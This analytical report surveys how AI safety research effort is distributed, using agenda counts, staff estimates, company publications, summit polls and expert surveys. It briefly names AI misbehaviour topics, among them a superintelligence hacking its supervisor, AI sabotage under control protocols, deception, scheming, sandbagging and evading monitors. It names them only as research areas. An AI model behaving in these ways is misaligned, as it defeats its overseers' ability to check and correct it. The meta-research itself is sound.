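|---|---|
| Theory of change | Find better ways to supervise more capable models than training on human ratings, check whether they fail as models improve, and measure where they break |
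| General approach | Engineering |
| Target case | Average |
| Problem addressed | A superintelligence can hack the software that supervises it |
| Some names | Joshua Engels, Nora Belrose, David Baek |
| Critiques | Two |
| Funders | Those of the AI companies and of EleutherAI, a non-profit research group |
| Estimated staff | 2–20 full-time equivalents |
| Outputs | Four papers |

The "theory of change" is the compilers' account of how the work could make AI safer. The general approach can be engineering, studying a model's behaviour, studying its internal algorithms, or mathematics and philosophy. The target case is how hard alignment would have to be for the agenda to be the right response. In the optimistic case, for example, a model's written reasoning faithfully reflects how it reached its answer, while in the worst case AI systems commonly seek power and can hide it. The compilers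 took the scheme for the approach and target case from Richard Ngo and filled in both with their best guesses.

The count of four papers depends heavily on where the compilers drew the boundaries between agendas. Two of the four are also listed as outputs of other agendas, and leaving them out would reduce the count to two. A third, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, is also listed as a critique of the closely related agenda on AIs that supervise the improvement of other AIs. The compilers filed a paper whose title begins "Weak to Strong Generalization" under methods that use existing models to align later ones, and including it here would raise the count from four to five.

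### What the 2025 edition lists

Adding up the counts for the individual agendas gives these totals:

| Category | What the work involves | Agendas | Outputs | Share of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box safety | Shaping and supervising what current models do, mostly without looking inside them | 25 | 222 | 29% |
| White-box safety | Interpretability | 14 | 202 | 26% |
| Evals | Tests of abilities and behaviour, including deliberate attacks on models | 12 | 183 | 24% |
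| Theory | Mathematics and philosophy of agents, goals and corrigibility | 9 | 65 | 8% |
| Multi-agent first | Many AI systems, or AI within society and its institutions | 6 | 62 | 8% |
| Make AI solve it | AI that supervises, explains or helps align other AI | 5 | 25 | 3% |
| Safety by construction | Designs meant to come with assurances of safety | 3 | 13 | 2% |

Another 54 outputs appear under the names of AI companies. Red-teaming, in which researchers attack models to see what goes wrong, has the most outputs of any agenda, with 57. Sparse coding is second, with 44. It tries to break a model's internal activity into features that each stand for a recognisable concept.

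These shares are rough because the same paper can count several times. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, for instance, appears under OpenAI and three separate agendas. The shares also cover only technical work. The review excludes policy and strategy, and so most people who work on governance, along with most work on misuse.

The number of agendas in a category depends partly on how finely the compilers divided it. The Shallow Review website's *Evals* (2025) has separate entries for tests of deception (13 papers), scheming (7) and sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test (9). But the deception entry gives sandbagging as an example. Merging all three would leave ten evals agendas instead of twelve, and the merged agenda would be among the largest in the review.

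Counts of how many agendas address a given problem have the same limitation. The Shallow Review website's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) lists 24 agendas that would help with the difficulty of specifying human values and six that would help with AI's tendency to resist correction, but the six could employ more people than the 24. The list of problems comes from one researcher, David "davidad" Dalrymple, and the website describes it as one particular view of the field.

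Another compiler would draw a different map. In *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025), a postdoctoral researcher at CHAI puts three techniques in a single category for teaching AI human values:

- training on human feedback
- inferring people's goals from their behaviour
- training a model to follow a written constitution

Arb Research spreads similar work across at least three agendas, one of which is in a section on the psychology of models. The CHAI researcher says the taxonomy is probably biased towards the areas they know best.

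### How many people work on each agenda

Most entries include an estimate of staff in full-time equivalents, so two people who each spend half their time on an agenda should count as one. Arb Research gives no formula for these estimates, and many of them are very wide ranges.

| Agenda | Aim | Estimated staff | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment | Improve a model's behaviour step by step, mainly through training | over 500 | 43 |
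| Reverse engineering | Work out the algorithms inside a model | 100–200 | 33 |
| Sparse coding | Break a model's activity into recognisable concepts | 50–100 | 44 |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | Check a model's written reasoning for signs of deception | 10–100 | 17 |
| Guaranteed-safe AI | Get AI to produce outputs that provably meet a safety specification | 10–100 | 5 |
| Control | Get useful work from an AI that may be trying to sabotage it | 5–50 | 22 |
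| Learning-theoretic agenda | Build a mathematical theory of agents and what it means to align them | 3 | 6 |

The estimates are most precise for very small agendas, where the compilers can count individual researchers, and least precise for work spread across companies and universities, where researchers may not know how much of their time counts toward an agenda.

Counting staff and counting outputs can give opposite impressions of an agenda's size. Iterative alignment has fewer than one listed output for every ten people, while the learning-theoretic agenda has two per person. These ratios are not a good measure of productivity, because the people doing iterative alignment are mostly on the teams at AI companies that train each model after its initial pretraining, and much of their work goes into making models behave better rather than writing papers.

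Adding up the staff estimates for a whole category may count some people more than once. For the 14 interpretability agendas, the total is between 384 and 934 people, compared with roughly 600 technical researchers at all known safety organisations in September 2025. That total is possible, because some interpretability researchers work elsewhere, mainly at universities. But the entries for "pragmatic interpretability" and "other interpretability" list the same ten names and give the same estimate of 30–60 people. One of those names is Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and so can't be spending much time on either agenda.

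Nanda is listed under five interpretability agendas. If each estimate counted him in full, rather than including a fifth of his time, he would add five people to the total instead of one. A landscape review could avoid this overcounting by first listing people and then dividing each person's time between agendas so that the shares add up to 100%. That would take far more than two hours per entry and require help from many researchers.

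### What appeared and what vanished

The review had about 200 links in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025. Arb Research says that the field has grown and that its own search was more thorough. It estimates that the field grows around 20% a year, which would have raised the count from 300 to 360. So about 440 of the 500 extra links probably come from a more thorough search or a looser standard for inclusion.

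The main division also changed, from attempts to control AI versus attempts to understand it in the 2024 edition to black-box versus white-box work in the 2025 edition. Arb Research says it now groups agendas less by their charismatic leaders and more by the type of solution. It added sections on AI companies, training data, systems of many AIs, and written specifications of how a model should behave. People were already writing specifications for models before 2025, so a new section doesn't necessarily mean a new kind of research.

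At least one of the agendas, emergent misalignment, really was new. Researchers found that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave much more generally. The agenda had 17 outputs in the 2025 edition and an estimated 10–50 people working on it.

It is harder to tell when an agenda has ended. In 2023, Leech and colleagues listed inactive ideas in a "graveyard" in *Appendices to the live agendas*. They included debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question to help a person judge the answer, but noted that the work continued under other names. The 2025 edition lists debate as a live agenda again, under its old name, with six outputs and researchers at Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute. The graveyard also included Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence, but some of its people and ideas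 now appear under guaranteed-safe AI.

A review can also omit an agenda by mistake. A researcher commented on *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024* (2024) that the 2023 edition had listed him under "Social-instinct AGI" but the new one had left him out. The compilers restored the section. The 2025 edition lists his work under "Brainlike-AGI Safety". Someone who compared only the headings of the three editions could conclude that one agenda had ended and another had begun, although the same person had been working on much the same problem throughout.

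### Maps drawn by software

Software can sort far more texts than a few people can read. In *Researching Alignment Research* (2022), Kirchner and colleagues used software to sort alignment papers and forum posts into five clusters, which they labelled agent alignment, alignment foundations, tool alignment, AI governance and value alignment. The software first turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for texts with similar content. It then groups the texts using k-means, a method that places a chosen number of centres among the texts, assigns each text to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its texts, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

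The person running the software chooses the number of clusters, and this can decide which agendas seem to exist. Suppose six papers have just one number each, for how much they rely on experiments:

1, 2, 5, 6, 12, 13

With three clusters, the best grouping is {1, 2}, {5, 6} and {12, 13}. With two, it is {1, 2, 5, 6} and {12, 13}, so the first two groups merge even though the research is the same. Analysts can't choose the number of clusters from a measure of fit alone, because adding clusters always makes the texts lie closer to their centres. Here the total squared distance to the centres is 17.5 with two clusters, 1.5 with three, and zero if every paper has its own cluster. As with latent class models, analysts therefore usually penalise extra clusters or choose a number that gives interpretable groups.

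The search terms determine which papers get onto the map. A search for "alignment" also finds papers on lining up sequences, which are unrelated to AI safety, and Arb Research had to filter some of these out. Narrower terms miss relevant work. Of the sparse coding papers in the 2025 review, only one has any of Arb Research's three search terms in its title. Some of the others may have one in the abstract, but many researchers who study how models work don't describe their work as safety research.

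Collecting everything by a list of known safety researchers avoids this problem but biases the map. The map includes their papers regardless of wording, but includes equally relevant papers by other people only if they contain a search phrase. This will make the established community look more central than it is.

Estimates of the field's size can vary widely with the counting rules. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, used software to identify safety papers and estimated that they made up about 2% of AI research from 2017 to 2022. The figure for 2026 conference papers is 8.3% (see "Who counts as an AI safety researcher, and who has surveyed them?"). Part of the gap must be growth, but the two counts also used different definitions and looked at different publications, so they can't be compared to measure a trend.

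### What the companies publish

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) counted safety papers published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024, and sorted them by approach. It included work on making AI systems unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or be misused on a large scale. Published summaries of the study give different numbers of papers. The number is 61 on the website of IAPS, the think tank that produced the study, and 80, sorted into nine approaches, in another summary.

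Eighty papers are few for a comparison of three companies across nine approaches. That is an average of about three papers per company for each approach, so a few missing papers could easily change which company seems to lead on one, and some may have been missing. In a comment on Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024), a post that linked to the study, Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind wrote that the study's data file left out about half of his company's work on mechanistic interpretability in that period. He had checked the field he knew best and suspected that the rest of the data was just as unreliable.

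In a much larger later study, *Real World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moore and colleagues started with 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. Their data on papers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites came from Delaney and colleagues, so any gaps in that data could carry over. They identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, about one in eight, and found that the companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release.

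The result in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* depends on a broader idea of safety. Strauss and colleagues point out that Delaney and colleagues covered only technical work done before a model is deployed. Strauss's team was mainly interested in problems after deployment, such as biased or false answers to real users. Their map shows a gap where a company publishes a lot about deceptive superintelligence and little about medical errors, though many AI safety researchers would consider those priorities about right.

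The 2025 Shallow review lists 21 outputs from Anthropic, 14 from Google DeepMind, 13 from OpenAI and six from Meta. These lists are selective, and they understate OpenAI's work. Arb Research says much of OpenAI's public safety work is now in its system cards, the long documents it releases with new models. A system card might describe dozens of experiments that another company would publish as several papers.

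Outsiders can't count the safety work that AI companies keep private. Arb Research uses only public information, and even its list of Anthropic's safety teams has question marks where it wasn't sure who led them. It estimates that safety teams make up less than 5% of staff at each of the five large Western developers it covers, but a company can also move safety work into teams with other names. Meta says it has integrated safety into its capabilities research, which makes its safety researchers especially hard to identify.

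Secrecy can also distort measures of change over time. Suppose a company has 20 people studying how to monitor its AI agents, and they publish ten papers in a year. The next year it has 40 people on the work, but it decides that the results would help an AI evade the monitors and publishes only two papers. A review based on papers would show the agenda shrinking by 80%, even though its staff had doubled.

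## Does the work match the priorities they state?

The work matches their stated priorities only in part. The leading figures who answered the 2026 summit poll mostly want additional resources to go to policy, advocacy and work on the danger of people seizing power with AI, but most of the work that anyone has counted is technical. The field may still have the right balance, because someone can want additional resources to go to a small area and still think technical work should get the largest share overall.

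### What summit attendees want more of

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security asked whether the community should direct more or fewer resources to various risks "on the current margin". Respondents answered on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). AI-enabled human takeover, in which people use AI to seize power and perhaps make their rule permanent, averaged +0.78. Better futures work, which aims to make the long-term future good as well as to prevent catastrophe, averaged +0.51. Misaligned AI takeover, the focus of most alignment research, averaged −0.14.

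Support for work on human takeovers was broad but not very strong. Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more or much more of it, and the mean score was +0.78, which gives a total of about 46 points. If those 43 had all chosen "more" and the rest "no change", the total would have been 43. So either very few people chose "much more", or people who wanted less cancelled out most of the extra points from those who did.

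On average, respondents had almost no preference between more and fewer resources for misaligned AI. Their scores add up to −8, so the mean would have been zero if eight people had answered one step higher. But people who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more resources, and the rest leaned towards fewer. People who expect AGI in 2040 may be counting on another decade of alignment research, and so worry more about what humans will do with AI that obeys them.

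Some respondents based their answers on who else would deal with a problem. One thought that national security agencies would probably handle AI-enabled bioterrorism in the near term, but that an authoritarian state was more likely to come from those agencies. This respondent therefore wanted the community to put less into preventing bioterrorism and more into preventing an authoritarian state. Another gave human takeover a high score partly because politicians and the public might find it easier to understand. Neither argument implies that misaligned AI is a smaller danger.

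The organisers also asked which of 14 sub-fields most needed significantly more resources, and 58 people chose up to three each. The leading choices were advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy (pressing companies to change what they do) and US-China relations. Technical safety research came tenth, chosen by 15% (about nine people). If everyone had picked three sub-fields at random, about 21% (3 ÷ 14) would have chosen each one.

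One respondent chose sub-fields that would prepare society for a serious AI crisis short of an existential catastrophe. They expected events after such a crisis to depend heavily on what people had prepared, and thought a fairly small community could make a large difference.

### Pausing or slowing AI

The summit's published scores don't cover slowing AI development. One respondent would have made slowing down a separate category and given it "much more", because every plan that involved going at full speed looked fragile to them.

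The best figure for alignment researchers is from AE Studio's 2024 survey, in which Berg and colleagues found that roughly two-thirds supported pausing or slowing AI development. With about 125 respondents, the margin of error from chance alone is about 8 points, so most of the people who answer this kind of open post probably favoured a pause or slowdown. But they may not have agreed on a policy, since a worldwide halt and a law that makes companies test each model for an extra three months would both slow AI down.

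Field asked a more specific question: when should people build AGI? He defined AGI as AI that is better at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics than the best human scientists. Respondents could choose from four answers:

- never
- eventually, but not soon
- soon, but not as fast as possible
- as fast as possible

Most of the safety researchers chose "eventually, but not soon", so they wanted a delay, not a permanent ban. There were only about seven of them, though. Field also writes that "36" industry respondents preferred rapid development. The 36 must be a percentage, because the industry group had only 14 people, and five of 14 is 36%.

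Across all of Field's respondents, those who wanted AGI soon were more likely to think AI would stay under control. They gave an average rating of 3.4 out of 5 to the statement that people can always turn off AIs that misbehave, compared with 1.8 from those who never wanted AGI.

Few people work full-time on persuading others to slow down AI development. In the September 2025 count of known safety organisations, groups classed as advocacy had about 79 full-time-equivalent staff out of roughly 1,100. Of the 79, 20 were at Pause AI, and not all of the others were campaigning for a slowdown. An alignment researcher can support a pause and keep doing research without being inconsistent.

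### Which technical research experts favour

Joe O'Brien of the think tank IAPS and seven co-authors looked only at technical work. For their *Expert Survey*, they invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of AI reliability and security, and 53 did so between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents were encouraged to rate only the areas they knew, by saying how far they agreed with two statements on a scale from 1 to 5:

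- **Importance:** solving the area's main problems, and using the solutions, would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI (more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage).
- **Tractability:** about $10 million of extra funding over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two means to get a "promise" score out of 25. They ranked the 76 areas that had at least three ratings for each statement.

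| Rank | Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Predicting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| 2 | Testing for abilities related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 |
| 3 | Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 |
| 4 | Overseeing and monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
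| 5 | Testing for cyberattack abilities | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 |
| 74 | Why models with very many parameters can still generalise | 2.00 | 3.33 | 6.67 |
| 75 | Which solutions training algorithms tend to find | 2.67 | 2.33 | 6.22 |
| 76 | How a model's error changes as training adjusts it | 2.00 | 2.33 | 4.67 |

The experts clearly preferred testing and monitoring AI systems to studying the mathematics of how training works. The exact ranking of the areas is much less certain, because the survey collected 546 assessments for 105 areas, or about five per area. Only three people rated the importance of the top area, and all three gave it 5. If one of them had given it 3, its promise score would have dropped to 18.4 and it would have come sixth. The area with the most ratings, finding abilities that a model hides or that nobody has measured, came sixth, and its sixteen raters largely agreed.

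The $10 million limit also puts expensive work at a disadvantage. Access control, which restricts who can reach a model and how, scored 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability. Protecting the supply chain for AI software and hardware scored 4.57 and 3.00. O'Brien and colleagues suggest larger, coordinated programmes for such areas.

The survey can't confirm or contradict the summit's main preferences. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately left out policy and governance, and too few people rated ways of reducing the concentration of power in AI for that area to be ranked.

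### Priorities beside effort

The effort figures in the table below come mainly from two sources. The staff numbers are from the September 2025 count of safety organisations. The output numbers are from Arb Research's catalogue of technical research for the year to November 2025, and the percentages are shares of the 772 outputs it lists by agenda. (For the flaws in these counts, see "Who works on which research agenda?".)

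Money is harder to count. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest of the field's funders, warns that its numbers are often best guesses and that some money may be counted twice because funders also give to one another. Coefficient Giving reportedly gave away about $1 billion in 2025 across all causes, but the bulletin says the amount that went to undisclosed AI safety grants is unknown.

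This section's only breakdown by topic is second-hand. Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks* (2026), a page of automated fact checks, cites a LessWrong analysis of technical safety grants that Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, made in 2024. The grants totaled $28 million, of which 68% (about $19 million) went to evaluations and benchmarks.

| Stated priority | Who stated it | Latest count of effort | Do they differ? |
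|---|---|---|---|
| More work on AI-enabled human takeover | Summit attendees | 2 staff at one organisation devoted to lock-in risk; no count of work elsewhere | Probably |
| More better futures work | Summit attendees | No count | Unknown |
| More advocacy | Summit attendees | About 79 staff | Yes, though it is unclear by how much |
| More policy and governance | Summit attendees | About 410 other non-technical staff | Yes, but the area has grown quickly |
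| More corporate advocacy and work on China–US relations | Summit attendees | No separate count | Unknown |
| Slightly less work on misaligned AI takeover | Summit attendees | About 600 technical staff, on this and other risks | Hardly |
| More thought about AI character | Several summit memos | Up to 24 outputs (3%) | Possibly |
| A pause or slowdown | Alignment researchers in AE Studio's survey | 20 staff at Pause AI; no count of others | Not comparable, because this is a view on policy |
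| Tests of dangerous abilities | O'Brien's experts | 183 outputs from evaluations of all kinds (24%); about $19 million in 2024 | No |
| Safety of many interacting AI systems | O'Brien's experts, who put every area of it in their top 30 | 62 outputs (8%); 11 staff at two specialist groups | Possibly |
| Security of models and data centres | O'Brien's experts, for importance | No count | Unknown |
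| Less emphasis on features and circuits inside models | O'Brien's experts, who ranked it 60th of 76 | 77 outputs (10%) | Possibly, but the raters disagreed |

Work and stated priorities match most clearly in testing, which the experts in O'Brien's survey rated highly and which gets a large share of both papers and grants. There is no count of work on several of the summit's priorities. The count of two staff in the first row is certainly too low to cover all work on human takeovers, because researchers at broader governance organisations also study the subject.

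### Is "mismatch" the right word?

"Mismatch" suggests that people say one thing and do another, but the summit asked only how the *next* resources should differ from present ones. Suppose someone thinks technical research is five times as important as advocacy, and that doubling the staff in either area would do good in proportion to its importance. The value of one more person is then roughly the area's importance divided by the number of people already in it:

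- technical research: 5 ÷ 600 ≈ 0.008
- advocacy: 1 ÷ 79 ≈ 0.013

This person would send the next recruit to advocacy. But if they could reassign all 679 people, they would put about 566 in technical research and 113 in advocacy, a ratio of five to one. That would mean moving only 34 people. They could leave technical research off their list of three sub-fields and still want most of the field to work in it.

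The summit's scores still mean something. If attendees had been happy with the current division of resources, they would have had no reason to rate human takeover almost a full point above misaligned AI. They evidently wanted some change in that direction, but the scores can't show how much. (For the different ways people understood "more resources", see "How much do the answers depend on the wording?".)

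O'Brien's importance ratings are a better test because the statement respondents rated doesn't mention extra funding. Ten people rated reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which one model's judgements help train another, and their mean importance rating was 3.10, close to neutral. The method is part of what Arb Research calls iterative alignment, an agenda that more than 500 people work on. Respondents rated access control far more important. On these figures, effort does not seem to match rated importance.

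I don't put much weight on that comparison, though. Only four people rated access control, and nobody has counted the security staff at AI companies. Experts may also give a mature method a low rating because companies already get most of the benefit from it.

Disagreement among the experts is another problem. Seven people rated the importance of analysing features and circuits, with a mean of 3.43 and a variance of 2.95. Only two sets of answers fit those figures:

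- 5, 5, 4, 4, 4, 1, 1
- 5, 5, 5, 4, 2, 2, 1

Either way, most of them thought the area was important. It came 60th partly because two or three people strongly or moderately disagreed, which is a weak reason to say the field does too much of it.

Some of the people stating the priorities also don't do the work. The alignment researchers AE Studio surveyed ranked evaluations and interpretability first, and those two categories make up half of the outputs Arb Research lists. Technical researchers therefore seem to work mostly on what they favour. Their work differs more from what summit attendees, who include funders and policy people, want to expand.

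That gap may be closing. Similar estimates put non-technical staff at about 100 in 2022 and 500 in 2025, and technical staff at about 300 and 600, so the non-technical share grew from 25% to 45%. The 2022 count was incomplete, which may exaggerate the shift, but part of it can be confirmed because about 75 of the non-technical staff in 2025 worked at the European AI Office and the UK's AI Security Institute, neither of which existed in 2022.

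### What else could explain the gaps?

Funders can influence what people work on, and the best evidence of this is for evaluations. Besides the 2024 grants, O'Brien and colleagues mention $25 million from Open Philanthropy for benchmarks that test AI agents on consequential real-world tasks. They also describe Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for proposals, which planned $40 million in spending across 21 research areas, including ways to check whether models can hide dangerous behaviour. But AE Studio's respondents also ranked evaluations at the top in 2024, so funders may have been following researchers' preferences as much as shaping them.

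It is harder to tell whether funders are holding back policy and advocacy. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announces commitments that one technical research organisation received in 2025, from Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences among others. By comparison, the grants in Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* include:

- $5.4 million for the Oxford AI Governance Initiative
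- $3.0 million for the Centre for the Governance of AI
- $2.3 million for Global Shield, for advocacy on global catastrophic risks

These three add up to $10.7 million, about a third of FAR.AI's total, but they are only examples, and FAR.AI's commitments may cover several years. If Coefficient Giving's private grants go disproportionately to advocacy, the public list makes advocacy look more neglected than it is.

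One critic fears that if most of the field's money comes from people who got rich from Anthropic shares, funding will lean even further towards technical research, at the expense of activism, regulation and treaties. This prediction is about future donors, so it can't explain how people divided their time in 2025.

A shortage of money and a shortage of people can also be hard to tell apart. The broad view in the summit memos was that talent, not funding, limits the field. But of the 31 respondents to O'Brien's survey who prioritised preparing for dangerous capabilities, five wrote that the main obstacle was a lack of funding for top talent. Both views could be right if the people safety organisations want to hire can earn much more at AI companies.

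The number of available jobs probably matters too. Advocacy groups had only about 79 full-time-equivalent staff, so a researcher who wanted to switch would have had few potential employers. One summit respondent thought that most AI safety fellowships act as internship programmes for AI companies. They were fine with that but wanted the field to do more, above all to recruit experienced people who could start and lead organisations. If they are right about the fellowships, that fits the idea that the available jobs and training lead people into technical work, but I haven't found figures on how many people apply for each advocacy job.

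Researchers may also lack the skills for the areas that leaders want to expand. Of the 43 respondents to O'Brien's survey who gave their background, 84% came from machine learning or computer science and 7% (three people) from public policy or governance. Someone who has spent ten years training models can quickly start testing them for deception, but may have little to offer in talks between the United States and China. The survey was aimed at technical authors, so these percentages don't describe the whole field, but they suggest that many of its technical experts couldn't move into policy without retraining.

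Even within technical work, some important areas need unusual combinations of skills. Many of the areas that O'Brien's experts considered important but hard to advance are in security. Progress there may require knowledge of hardware, software and machine learning, so an interpretability researcher can't easily take over a project to secure a data centre.

Ease of publication is a plausible cause, but the main support for it is Berg and colleagues' untested suspicion about why people like evaluations and interpretability. Publication more clearly affects which work gets counted. Arb Research admits that its catalogue mostly captures problems "you can write a paper on already". It leaves out work such as persuading a legislator to change a bill or quietly fixing a company's security.

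AI companies' commercial needs probably best explain the largest block of technical work, iterative alignment. Most of the industry funds it, and a company has to make its models follow instructions to sell them, whether or not it worries about extinction. Dedicated safety teams are a small part of each company, and Arb Research estimates that they make up less than 1% of staff at one company.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that a developer may have an incentive to understate what a model can do in order to meet regulatory standards, and so could underinvest in finding hidden abilities. They also note that Anthropic has published work on finding them, so the incentive doesn't always prevent this research. Commercial needs can also favour the experts' priorities. One respondent worried that research into predicting new abilities, the top-ranked area, would also help developers build more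 capable models. If so, companies have a reason to pay for it.

None of this explains why there are so few advocates, because AI companies don't decide how many people campaign groups hire. Funders could find out why by paying for 50 new advocacy jobs. If groups filled them quickly with good people, a lack of money was probably the main limit. If the jobs stayed open for a year, the field would need to train or recruit different people before it could do what its leaders say they want.
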